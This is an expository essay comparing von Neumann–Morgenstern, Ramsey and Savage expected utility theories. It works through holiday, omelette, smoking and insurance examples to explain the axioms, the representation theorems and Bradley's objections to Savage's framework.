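# Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory as alternatives to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory

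## What do lotteries do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with her beliefs and desires, and its normative branch asks how they should fit together if she is rational. According to expected utility theory, the standard answer, she should prefer the option whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their version of the theory in 1944. The statistician Leonard Savage published his in 1954 and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for Jeffrey's theory soon afterwards. All of these versions use numbers to represent how much an agent wants things, but they differ over what she has to rank so that those numbers can be found. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version,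 she ranks lotteries.

*Expected Utility Theory* (Mongin 1997) traces the idea of averaging utilities to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work on the St Petersburg game, which offers a gambler a 1/2 chance of two guilders, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on forever. Each of these chances adds one guilder to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. Bernoulli proposed that they average the utility of the money instead of the money itself, and that utility grows with the logarithm of the sum. The average utility is then finite, and equals the utility of four guilders if we ignore the gambler's other wealth. But Bernoulli's proposal leaves it unclear what the utility numbers measure and why a rational agent should care about their average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed both problems by constructing the numbers from the agent's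 preferences.

### Rankings and numbers

A preference is an agent's ranking of two things as better, worse or equally good by her own standards. Anything she can rank is a prospect. Write A ≼ B when she ranks B at least as high as A. She strictly prefers B to A if A ≼ B but not B ≼ A, and she is indifferent, written A ~ B, if both hold. Economists often equate a preference with a choice, while most philosophers think of it as a judgement that explains the choice. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) combines the two views by treating a preference as a judgement that takes into account everything the agent cares about and comes with a disposition to choose accordingly.

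All three theories ask that preferences be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, finds compelling grounds for transitivity, which some philosophers think is part of what "better than" means, just as it is part of what "taller than" means. An agent whose preferences run in a circle may also pay for a series of trades that leaves her where she began. Completeness is harder to defend. A sensible person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people in the world to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015). Having no view is different from thinking the two equally good.

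Bradley thinks the best defence of completeness goes back to Jeffrey. It allows a rational agent to have gaps in her ranking, but she should be able to fill them without contradicting her existing preferences. Any condition that holds for every complete, rational ranking therefore constrains incomplete ones too. Being able to fill the gaps is a weaker requirement than completeness itself, which the classical theorems assume.

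If an agent has a complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of prospects, we can assign numbers to them so that better prospects get higher numbers and tied prospects get equal ones. These numbers are ordinal utilities. They represent only the order of the prospects, so any other numbers in the same order would do just as well, and this makes their averages meaningless. For example, an even chance between prospects with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for an even chance between prospects with utilities 0 and 5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the four prospects in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

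### Measuring a distance

Averaging utilities requires what economists call an interval or cardinal scale, on which the differences between numbers are meaningful. Suppose an agent choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, saw that one could find out by comparing Bangkok with a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

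A lottery is a prospect that yields each of its prizes with a stated probability. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and must choose between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. She will choose Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is tiny, and the ticket if it is close to 1. She will be indifferent at some chance in between, say 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the ticket's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. Since she is indifferent between Bangkok and the ticket, Bangkok's utility is also 0.75. If a 1/10 chance of Cardiff had been enough to make her indifferent, Bangkok's utility would have been 0.1, only slightly above Amsterdam's.

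The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok has to go at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each old number u becomes u′ = 4u + 1. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, is called a positive linear transformation. It preserves ratios of differences in utility, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff (0.75 against 0.25, or 3 against 1). It does not preserve ratios of the utilities themselves. Bangkok has 3/4 of Cardiff's utility on one scale and 4/5 on the other, so it is meaningless to call Bangkok "three quarters as good". The utilities also can't be compared between people, because two travellers could agree in every preference, including those over lotteries, even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it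 only the least bad option.

### The axioms and the theorem

The holiday example assumed without defence that the agent values a ticket at the average utility of its prizes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides a defence that starts from the agent's preferences. It is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent who accepts the axioms is therefore committed to ranking tickets by their expected utility.

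The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and an agent who ranks lotteries over them. The set of lotteries must be closed under mixing, meaning that for any lotteries L and M in the set and any probability p, the set also contains the compound lottery {pL, (1−p)M}, which yields a ticket for L with probability p and a ticket for M otherwise. A further assumption reduces compound lotteries to simple ones by the ordinary arithmetic of probability. If a fair coin decides whether our traveller gets the 3/4 ticket for Cardiff or just goes to Amsterdam, her overall chance of Cardiff is 3/8, and the theory treats this arrangement as the same prospect as a single ticket with a 3/8 chance. Formal presentations often build this assumption in by treating a lottery as just a probability distribution over outcomes. It is still a substantive assumption, as Mongin points out, and someone who enjoys the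 suspense of a second draw violates it.

Besides completeness and transitivity, there are two axioms. Continuity requires that if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and the lottery {pA, (1−p)C}, so the balancing point in the holiday example always exists. The axiom rules out any outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people balk at this when the outcome is their own death and the gain is ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. This is a good reply to anyone who says she would never take such a gamble, but it does less to show that someone who really did refuse them all would be irrational.

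The other axiom is independence. For any lotteries A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

Suppose one ticket gives a 30% chance of Cardiff and another a 30% chance of Bangkok, and both give Amsterdam the other 70% of the time. The independence axiom requires an agent who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok to prefer the Cardiff ticket, even if another city replaces Amsterdam on both tickets. The rationale is that a lottery never delivers two of its prizes together, so one prize cannot improve or spoil another the way milk can improve coffee in the same cup. Independence is the most disputed of the axioms, because many people make choices that violate it and stand by them on reflection, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom explicitly. According to Mongin, the theorem reached its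 modern axiomatic form only in the early 1950s, in work by Jacob Marschak and by Israel Herstein and John Milnor.

With these pieces in place, the theorem runs as follows. An agent's preferences over the lotteries are complete and transitive and obey continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≼ M if and only if EU(L) ≤ EU(M).

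The expected utility of a lottery L, written EU(L), is the sum p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …, where p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of L's prizes O₁, O₂, …. The function u is unique up to positive linear transformation.

Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* has an existence part and a uniqueness part. The existence part generalises the holiday example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any other outcome and a ticket that gives some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That chance becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, she is also indifferent to replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching ticket, and by reduction the result is equivalent to a single ticket whose chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. Since independence also makes her prefer a higher chance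 of the best outcome to a lower one, she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For instance, a lottery with a 40% chance of Bangkok, 30% of Cardiff and 30% of Amsterdam is equivalent to a 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.6 chance of Cardiff, so our traveller prefers Bangkok outright, which has utility 0.75. The uniqueness part shows that once the best and worst outcomes have their utilities, the matching tickets fix all the others.

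The utility numbers describe the agent's preferences, and nothing in the proof requires her to calculate with them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that they had practically defined utility as the quantity that can legitimately be averaged in this way, so it may not measure how strongly she wants things. There is a tempting argument that it does. If she prefers an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam to Bangkok for certain, then by algebra the utility gap between Cardiff and Bangkok is larger than the gap between Bangkok and Amsterdam on every permissible scale. It therefore seems that she must prefer Cardiff to Bangkok more strongly than she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam.

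Economists argued in the 1950s over whether these numbers also measure strength of preference, and most eventually rejected the inference. The theorem establishes only which numbers, once averaged, reproduce a person's preferences among lotteries. Strength of preference might follow some other function, and as Mongin explains, guaranteeing that the two agree would require a further axiom. A traveller who demands a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before she gives up Bangkok may be very fond of Bangkok, or she may just dislike gambling. John Harsanyi, who used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism, continued to defend the inference, which is natural and compatible with the theorem but not proved by it.

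### Where the lotteries run out

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the probabilities in every lottery are given. Economists since Frank Knight have called this choice under risk, as opposed to choice under uncertainty, where the agent has to judge the probabilities herself. Most decisions outside a casino are of the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit, where the outcome depends on the weather. Even good statistics for the region would not tell her the probability of a storm on this mountain today. She has to judge how far to trust the way the data were collected, and whether today resembles the days in the record.

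She could put her own estimate into the formula and work out an average, but the theory has no axiom about opinions. It therefore doesn't explain what it means to think a storm 30% likely, or whether a rational person's opinions have to obey the laws of probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left this out deliberately. They took probability to be long-run frequency because they wanted a firm basis for measuring utility. They noted that anyone who objected could axiomatise probability and preference together, but they left that for another occasion.

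The other difficulty is that the agent has to rank many gambles that nobody could offer. Closure under mixing means that, for any two outcomes and every probability between 0 and 1, her preferences must cover the gamble that yields one outcome with that probability and the other outcome otherwise. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble on which tomorrow will be fine if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot bring about fine weather, so setting up this gamble would require altering the causal relations in the world. The agent therefore has to imagine a world that works differently from the way she believes it does.

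People can have preferences about things that will never happen, so the fact that a lottery is hypothetical is not enough to object to it. A mountaineer can prefer a sunny summit to a cloudy one, though no one can give her either. It is much less clear what she is reporting when she compares a day of light cloud with a coin toss that makes the sky clear or stormy, or why her answer should affect whether she climbs today. Yet the theory uses comparisons like this one to measure how much she wants a clear sky. An expected utility theory for her situation would have to explain where the probabilities come from if nobody gives them to her, and what she should rank instead if such lotteries are too hard to imagine.

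## How does Savage get both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used known probabilities to measure utilities. If we knew an agent's utilities instead, we could use them to measure her probabilities. Suppose she is indifferent between 3 units of utility for certain and a gamble that gives her 10 units if it rains and 0 otherwise. Then she must think rain 30% likely. The mountaineer's case is harder because we start with neither her probabilities nor her utilities, and we seem to need each to find the other. Ramsey found a solution in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, and Savage later found a different one.

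### Ramsey's method

The traditional way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to offer her a bet on it and see what odds she will accept. Ramsey worried, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) summarise in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, that an extra pound may mean less to her the more pounds she has, and that she may like or dislike betting for its own sake. So he replaced real bets for money with preferences among gambles, whose prizes can be anything she values.

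He began with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, which he called "ethically neutral". For our mountaineer it might be that the number of pebbles on the summit is even. Suppose she prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b*, but is indifferent between these two gambles:

- *a* if the number is even, *b* if it is odd
- *b* if the number is even, *a* if it is odd

If she thought an even number more likely, she would prefer to get the better prize when the number is even. Since she doesn't mind which outcome gets her the better prize, her degree of belief in an even number is 1/2. We don't need to know how much better *a* is than *b* to use this test.

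The pebbles now serve as a fair coin for measuring values. Suppose she is indifferent between "*a* if even, *d* if odd" and "*b* if even, *c* if odd". If she values each gamble at the average value of its outcomes, and the letters also stand for those values, then ½*a* + ½*d* = ½*b* + ½*c*, and so *a* − *b* = *c* − *d*. Ramsey defined equal differences in value by indifference between such gambles. With some further axioms, he could build a scale from equal differences and give every outcome a number.

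Once the outcomes have numerical values, her preferences can be used to measure her other degrees of belief. If she is indifferent between *a* for certain and a gamble that yields *b* in a storm and *c* otherwise, her degree of belief in a storm is (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). For example, if she is indifferent between a certain 6 and a gamble that yields 10 in a storm and 5 otherwise, her degree of belief in a storm is (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 1/5. The 10 has to include whatever the storm itself is worth to her.

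The formula works only if every such trio of outcomes gives the same answer, which Ramsey took as an axiom. Gaifman and Liu object that the only motive for this axiom is convenience. By elementary algebra, it is equivalent to assuming that the agent values these gambles at their expected utility, which is most of what one would hope to prove. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott says that Ramsey also left his theorem somewhat incomplete, and offers a replacement that doesn't need neutral propositions. Hardly anyone knew of Ramsey's theory before Savage's book appeared.

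### States, outcomes and acts

Savage introduces his objects of preference in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) with the example of making an omelette. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelette. There is a sixth egg, which may be rotten, and you must use it now or waste it.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
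| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

Each column is a state, which is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. An event is a set of states. The cells contain outcomes, which can be anything the agent cares about that might happen to her. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act.

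Savage puts all the uncertainty in the states. If you don't know whether the egg is rotten or whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, he uses four states, one for each combination of answers. If breaking the egg into the bowl might lead to a further decision about breakfast, he includes that decision in the act, which becomes breaking the egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, having toast.

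The table lists three acts, but any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act in Savage's theory. With two states and six outcomes there are 36 acts, and the agent must rank them all. They include constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, such as a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. Many critics doubt that anyone can rank an act like that, but Savage uses constant acts to define preferences between outcomes. The agent prefers one outcome to another if she prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second.

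### The axioms

P1 requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts. Savage considered allowing gaps in the ranking but guessed that this would take away much of the theory's power and add little realism. He had no conclusive argument for transitivity either. He reported that he felt the same discomfort when he found his preferences were circular as when he found his beliefs were contradictory, and that he had no difficulty reversing one of the preferences.

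P2 is the sure-thing principle. It requires the ranking of two acts to ignore the states in which they have the same outcome. Savage leads up to it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. This reasoning concerns what he would prefer if he knew something, while Savage's theory contains only preferences among acts. P2 captures the idea using acts alone, as in this example with three possible kinds of weather:

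| Act | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
| g | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| f′ | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| g′ | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Cardiff |

The acts f and g have different outcomes only if it rains or snows. In dry weather, both lead to Amsterdam. Replacing Amsterdam with Cardiff in both acts gives f′ and g′. According to P2, an agent who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. P2 has the same rationale as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is that only one state is actual. Critics object to both axioms by citing Allais's choices and later ones devised by Daniel Ellsberg.

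P2 allows Savage to define preference given an event. To find out whether the agent prefers one act to another given rain, we change both acts so that they agree whenever it doesn't rain, and see which of the modified acts she prefers. P2 guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on how we make them agree. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between every pair of acts given that event, which means she treats it as practically impossible.

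P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way given any event that isn't null. It is therefore partly a rule for describing outcomes, since the description has to include any feature of the state that affects how good the outcome is. For example, someone buying either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic may prefer the bathing suit, but not given that the picnic is nowhere near water. This doesn't violate P3, because Savage doesn't count owning a bathing suit as an outcome. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim.

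Under P4, an agent who would rather have a dollar prize depend on one event than on another should make the same choice when the prize is a penny or a holiday. Savage concedes that she might think harder about the dollar, but he sets this aside by assuming that thinking takes no effort. P5 adds only that she prefers some outcome to another. If she were indifferent among all outcomes, we could not infer her beliefs from her choices between bets.

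P6, a more technical postulate, applies when an agent prefers act h to act g. It requires that, for any outcome, however good or bad, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that she would still prefer h if that outcome replaced what g or h yields on any one of them. Like the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, P6 rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to ignore. Savage argues that if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she could surely toss a coin, even one she doesn't think is fair, so many times that adding any particular sequence of heads and tails to the less attractive event would not change her preference.

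However, P6 forces the set of states to be infinite. A cook who recognised only the states "good" and "rotten" could maximise expected utility and still violate P6, so a violation is no evidence of irrationality. P1 to P5, by contrast, hold for anyone who maximises expected utility. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, therefore class P6 as a richness condition that the expected utility formula does not require, although Savage needs it for his proof.

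### From preferences to probabilities

Savage starts his proof by defining what it means for an agent to find one event more probable than another. Suppose she has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. We offer her a dollar if she picks a good one, and we promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If she picks the brown egg, then she finds it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. Because we will exchange both eggs, she cares whether they are good only because of the dollar, much as Ramsey's agent cared whether the neutral proposition was true only because of the prizes.

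One event is at least as probable for an agent as another if she ranks "the prize if the first event occurs" at least as high as "the prize if the second occurs". P4 ensures that the comparison doesn't depend on which prize is used, and P5 ensures that she prefers some outcome to another, so that there is a prize to use.

This ordering of events has the properties we expect of probability. It is complete and transitive because her ranking of acts is. No event is less probable than an impossible one, and a certain event is more probable than an impossible one. It is also additive, meaning that adding the same event to two others doesn't change their order, provided it overlaps with neither. In the weather table, if she prefers f to g, that means she finds rain more probable than snow, since Cardiff is the better prize. By P2 she then prefers f′ to g′, which means she finds "rain or dry" more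 probable than "snow or dry".

An ordering of events can have all these properties and still fit no assignment of probabilities. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found such an ordering of the events formed from just five states. Savage avoids this problem with P6, which supplies events fine enough to measure the others.

Suppose an agent finds all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses equally probable. Exactly one of them must occur, so each has a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose also that she would rather stake a prize on rain than on 307 of these results, but would not prefer rain to 308 of them. Her probability of rain is then more than 307/1,024, or about 0.2998, and no more than 308/1,024, or about 0.3008. With twenty tosses there are 1,048,576 results, and the same comparisons narrow her probability to a range less than a millionth wide.

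Savage uses P6 to construct equally probable events without assuming that the agent has a fair coin. He shows that she can divide any event into two parts plus a remainder large enough to make up the difference between the parts. She can then divide the remainder in the same way, adding a piece to each part and leaving a new remainder at most half as probable as the last. Continuing forever yields two equally probable halves. Dividing the halves yields quarters, then eighths, and so on, which replace the coin sequences. For any event, we count how many of these pieces, taken together, she considers less probable than the event, and divide by the total number of pieces. As the pieces get finer, this fraction approaches the agent's subjective probability for the event.

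Savage proves that this is the only probability function that matches her ordering of events. Her conditional preferences also yield the usual conditional probabilities, where the probability of B given D is the probability of "B and D" divided by the probability of D. His probabilities add up over any finite number of incompatible events, but he did not require them to add up over an infinite series, because he knew of no argument that violating this requirement would be unreasonable. He also proves that, for any fraction between 0 and 1, every event has a part with that fraction of its probability, which allows acts to imitate lotteries.

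### From acts to lotteries

Now that events have probabilities, every act with finitely many outcomes gives each outcome a probability. Savage shows that if two such acts give the same outcomes the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them, even if the outcomes depend on different events.

The agent is indifferent between two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. For two outcomes, this follows from the definition of equal probability, since she doesn't mind which of two equally probable events carries the prize. For more outcomes, Savage transforms one act into the other by exchanging outcomes between equally probable events. The agent is indifferent to each exchange, and by P2 this indifference doesn't depend on the rest of the act. After finitely many exchanges, the acts agree everywhere, except perhaps on a null event.

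So we can describe an act by its probabilities alone, say 0.3 for Cardiff, 0.4 for Bangkok and 0.3 for Amsterdam, which makes it a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery. Because any event can be divided in any proportion, every lottery over the outcomes has a matching act. Savage then checks that preferences among these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. P1 supplies completeness and transitivity, independence follows mainly from P2, and P6 supplies continuity. Compound lotteries reduce to simple ones because acts with the same overall probabilities are equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore applies and yields the utilities. Savage acknowledges that his proof of this step is theirs, "expressed, as the teacher used to say, in my own words".

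Savage therefore constructs lotteries from acts in his proof instead of assuming them. This is an advantage over von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory because nobody has to give the agent probabilities. But she has to rank enough acts to include an equivalent of every lottery in their theory.

For acts with finitely many outcomes, the result is that one act ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. The expected utility of an act that yields x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on event E₂, and so on, is

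P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + …

where P is the agent's subjective probability and u is her utility function. P is unique, and u is unique up to positive linear transformation.

For example, suppose the cook's utilities are 1 for a six-egg omelette, 0.95 for the same omelette with a saucer to wash, 0.75 for a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, and 0 for no omelette. If the probability that the egg is rotten is p, the bowl has an expected utility of 1 − p, and the saucer has 0.95(1 − p) + 0.75p = 0.95 − 0.2p. The bowl is better if p is below 1/16. However, the cook's preferences among the three acts in the table don't determine these numbers. A cook who chooses the saucer may be worried about the egg, or may just not mind washing up. As Gaifman and Liu point out, preferences in such a small problem only limit the possible probabilities and utilities, which is why Savage needs so many more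 acts.

P is unique for each agent, but two people can obey every axiom and still assign different probabilities to the same event. The axioms are only a test of whether an agent's own opinions fit together. Some people think probability in science should leave no room for such differences. Savage replied that some disagreements involve neither dishonesty nor bad reasoning, and that a large enough body of shared evidence will usually bring opinions close together.

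### Infinitely many outcomes and the limit on utility

P1 to P6 settle how to rank acts with finitely many outcomes, and Savage adds P7 for other acts. If the agent ranks one act no higher than each outcome a second act might yield, P7 requires her to rank the first act no higher than the second. The same holds with "no lower" in place of "no higher", and for preferences given an event.

Savage uses an example to show that P7 does not follow from P1 to P6. The states are the positive whole numbers. The set of even numbers has probability 1/2, but each number has probability 0. This is possible because Savage does not require the probability of an infinite set to equal the sum of its members' probabilities. The outcomes are the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. An agent ranks acts by their expected value plus a bonus, which is the limit of the probability that the act's outcome is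 within ε of 1, as ε shrinks to 0. Acts with finitely many outcomes never earn the bonus, so she ranks them by expected value alone. Her preferences satisfy P1 to P6.

An act that yields 0 at every odd number and 1 − 1/n at every even number n has an expected value of 1/2 and a bonus of 1/2. Its total of 1 is higher than any outcome can score, so by P7 no act should rank above it. But raising all the zeros to 3/4 increases the total to 1.375. Her preferences therefore violate P7, and she does not maximise expected utility.

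P7 lets Savage extend the theorem to every act whose utilities stay between some upper and lower limit. He thought there might be acts without such limits and considered adding an axiom to exclude them, but decided against it because statisticians often find it convenient to measure the loss from an error by its square, which has no upper limit. Later he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered, to Savage's surprise, that the axioms already imply a limit on utility.

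Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded, for a reason that goes back to the St Petersburg game. If utility had no upper limit, there would be an act with a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth at least 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth at least 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth at least 8, and so on. The agent would have to rank this act above every outcome, because cutting it off after enough prizes leaves an act whose expected utility is as large as we like. If we improve the first prize, P2 and P3 imply that she prefers the improved act to the original. But every outcome of the improved act is still worse than the original act, so P7 implies that she does not prefer it, which is a contradiction. A reader hints at this problem in a comment on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by comparing St Petersburg tickets sold at one dollar and at two.

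The contradiction disappears only if utility has an upper limit, and a similar argument shows that it must also have a lower limit. This is a strong conclusion, since none of the axioms is about the size of prizes. It even rules out Bernoulli's logarithmic utility if there is no limit to the money an agent might win, because the logarithm has no upper limit. Someone who believes that utility has no limit has a reason to doubt P7, or to restrict the theory to acts with finitely many outcomes, to which the argument does not apply.

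### Proofs without the detour

Savage's reliance on von Neumann and Morgenstern is avoidable. Abdellaoui and Wakker, who consider only acts with finitely many outcomes, keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with two weaker conditions. One rules out an infinite sequence of disjoint, equally probable, non-null events. The other, solvability, applies when an act is worse than a rival but would be better if we improved its outcome throughout some event. It requires that the event have a part where making the same improvement, and only there, would leave the agent indifferent between the two acts.

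To measure probabilities, we take an event with a small probability as a unit and mark off non-overlapping events, each as probable as the unit, until what remains is less probable than the unit. Suppose n events fit, and the event we want to measure is more probable than k of them combined, but not more probable than k + 1. Its probability then lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/n. Choosing a less probable unit narrows this range.

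Abdellaoui and Wakker then find the utilities directly, as in the holiday example but with events in place of tickets. Bangkok again has a utility of 0.75 if our traveller would exchange it for an act that yields Cardiff on an event with probability 0.75 and Amsterdam otherwise. They prove that the same rate of exchange holds inside any event. If an act yields Bangkok on an event with probability 0.4, she is indifferent between that and getting Cardiff on a part of the event with probability 0.3 and Amsterdam on the rest. By the sure-thing principle, we can replace outcomes this way one at a time, without changing the act's rank, until it yields only Cardiff or Amsterdam.

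This is the argument that established the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with the sure-thing principle in place of independence. It yields a more general theorem that includes Savage's theorem for acts with finitely many outcomes as a special case. The general theorem also covers agents whose probabilities are all rational numbers, and even some agents with finitely many states, though only if the states are equally probable and the agent ranks the outcomes at just two levels. Abdellaoui and Wakker also report Lorenz Hartmann's (2020) result that P3 is redundant in Savage's full system, because the other axioms, including P7, imply it. P3 is not redundant if we consider only acts with finitely many outcomes.

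Gaifman and Liu want to eliminate most constant acts. Their proof needs only two, one better than the other, and they assign the worse outcome a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1. These two acts are enough to measure all probabilities by Savage's method, since testing beliefs requires only one prize and one alternative to it. To find the utility of any other outcome, they use an event on which some act actually yields that outcome.

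Suppose the cook thinks the sixth egg is 80% likely to be good and is indifferent between two acts. The first yields the six-egg omelette if the egg is good and the outcome with utility 0 if it is rotten. The second yields the outcome with utility 1 on an event with probability 0.6, and the outcome with utility 0 otherwise. Then 0.8 times the omelette's utility equals 0.6, so its utility is 0.75. The cook never has to consider a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu have so far shown this only for acts with finitely many outcomes, but they argue that a theory of practical decisions needs no others.

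Gaifman and Liu also remove Savage's assumption that joining infinitely many events always gives another event. Savage needed it because his method of halving an event joins infinitely many pieces. He found it odd, since he didn't require probabilities to add up over infinite collections, but he saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu instead divide an event into many parts at once and shrink all the remainders together, stopping after finitely many steps. Without the assumption, an agent can satisfy P6 even if she gives no event a probability of exactly 1/2. Her probabilities are still unique, because some events have probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2.

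Even in this leaner theory, for any two acts and any event, the agent has to rank the act that has the first act's outcomes if the event occurs and the second's if it doesn't. P6 still requires infinitely many, ever less probable events. She may need to choose only between a bowl, a saucer and the bin, but her probabilities and utilities come from her ranking of infinitely many acts that she will never have the chance to perform.

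## Is it reasonable to rank everything Savage's theorem needs?

The number of acts in Savage's theory is only part of the difficulty. Many of them are acts that nobody could perform, and some hardly make sense. They arise because Savage lets an act assign any outcome to any state, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. This would be easier to accept if an agent could describe the states and outcomes in whatever way she found natural. But as Bradley explains, Savage's theory also makes three demands on the descriptions:

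- **Definite outcomes:** each act leads to exactly one outcome in each state.
- **State-independence:** an outcome is equally good in every state.
- **Act–state independence:** the states are no more or less probable if she chooses one act than if she chooses another.

An agent can often meet any one of these demands by drawing up her decision table carefully, but Bradley objects that she can rarely meet all three at once.

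### States that depend on the choice

Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and she divides the future into two states, one in which she lives to be old and one in which she dies young. She enjoys smoking, so smoking has the better outcome in both states, and by Savage's axioms she should smoke. This is bad advice, because smoking makes an early death more likely. Say a long life is worth 10 units of utility to her and the pleasure of smoking is worth 1, and her chance of a long life is 50% if she smokes and 80% if she quits. Then the expected utility of smoking is 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6, and the expected utility of quitting is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

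In its smoking example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Savage would need states that describe how the agent's body reacts to tobacco. For instance, there might be a 50% chance that she will reach old age whatever she does, a 30% chance that she will reach it only if she quits, and a 20% chance that she will die young whatever she does. Smoking is still worth 6 and quitting 8, but her choice no longer affects the probabilities of the states, and smoking no longer has the better outcome in all of them.

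This repair is somewhat circular. We have to know what she believes about the effects of smoking to know which states are independent of her acts. But Savage wanted to infer her beliefs from her preferences, and the sure-thing principle is a plausible rule for those preferences only if the states are independent of the acts.

### Bradley's health insurance example

Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. To add figures, suppose she earns £40,000 a year in good health and £10,000 in poor health, and a policy costs £2,000 and pays £20,000 if she falls ill.

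| Act | Good health | Poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | £38,000 | £28,000 |
| Don't buy | £40,000 | £10,000 |

If a pound is always worth the same to her, we can measure utility in thousands of pounds. Let *p* be her probability of falling ill. Buying has an expected utility of 38 − 10*p*, and not buying has 40 − 30*p*, so she should buy if *p* is above 1/10.

But the value of money may depend on her health. She might need it more when she is ill, because she would have to pay for things she can no longer do herself. If each pound is then worth twice as much to her, she should buy if *p* is above 1/19. Or she might enjoy money less when she is ill. If each pound is then worth half as much, she should buy only if *p* is above 2/11. A table that lists only incomes violates state-independence and could lead her to the wrong decision.

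The table may also violate act–state independence, because people with insurance sometimes take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose again that a pound is always worth the same to her, and that her probability of falling ill is 12%. Buying insurance looks worthwhile, at 36.8 against 36.4 for going without. But if being insured would raise the probability to 20%, buying is worth only 36, even before we count the harm of the extra illness.

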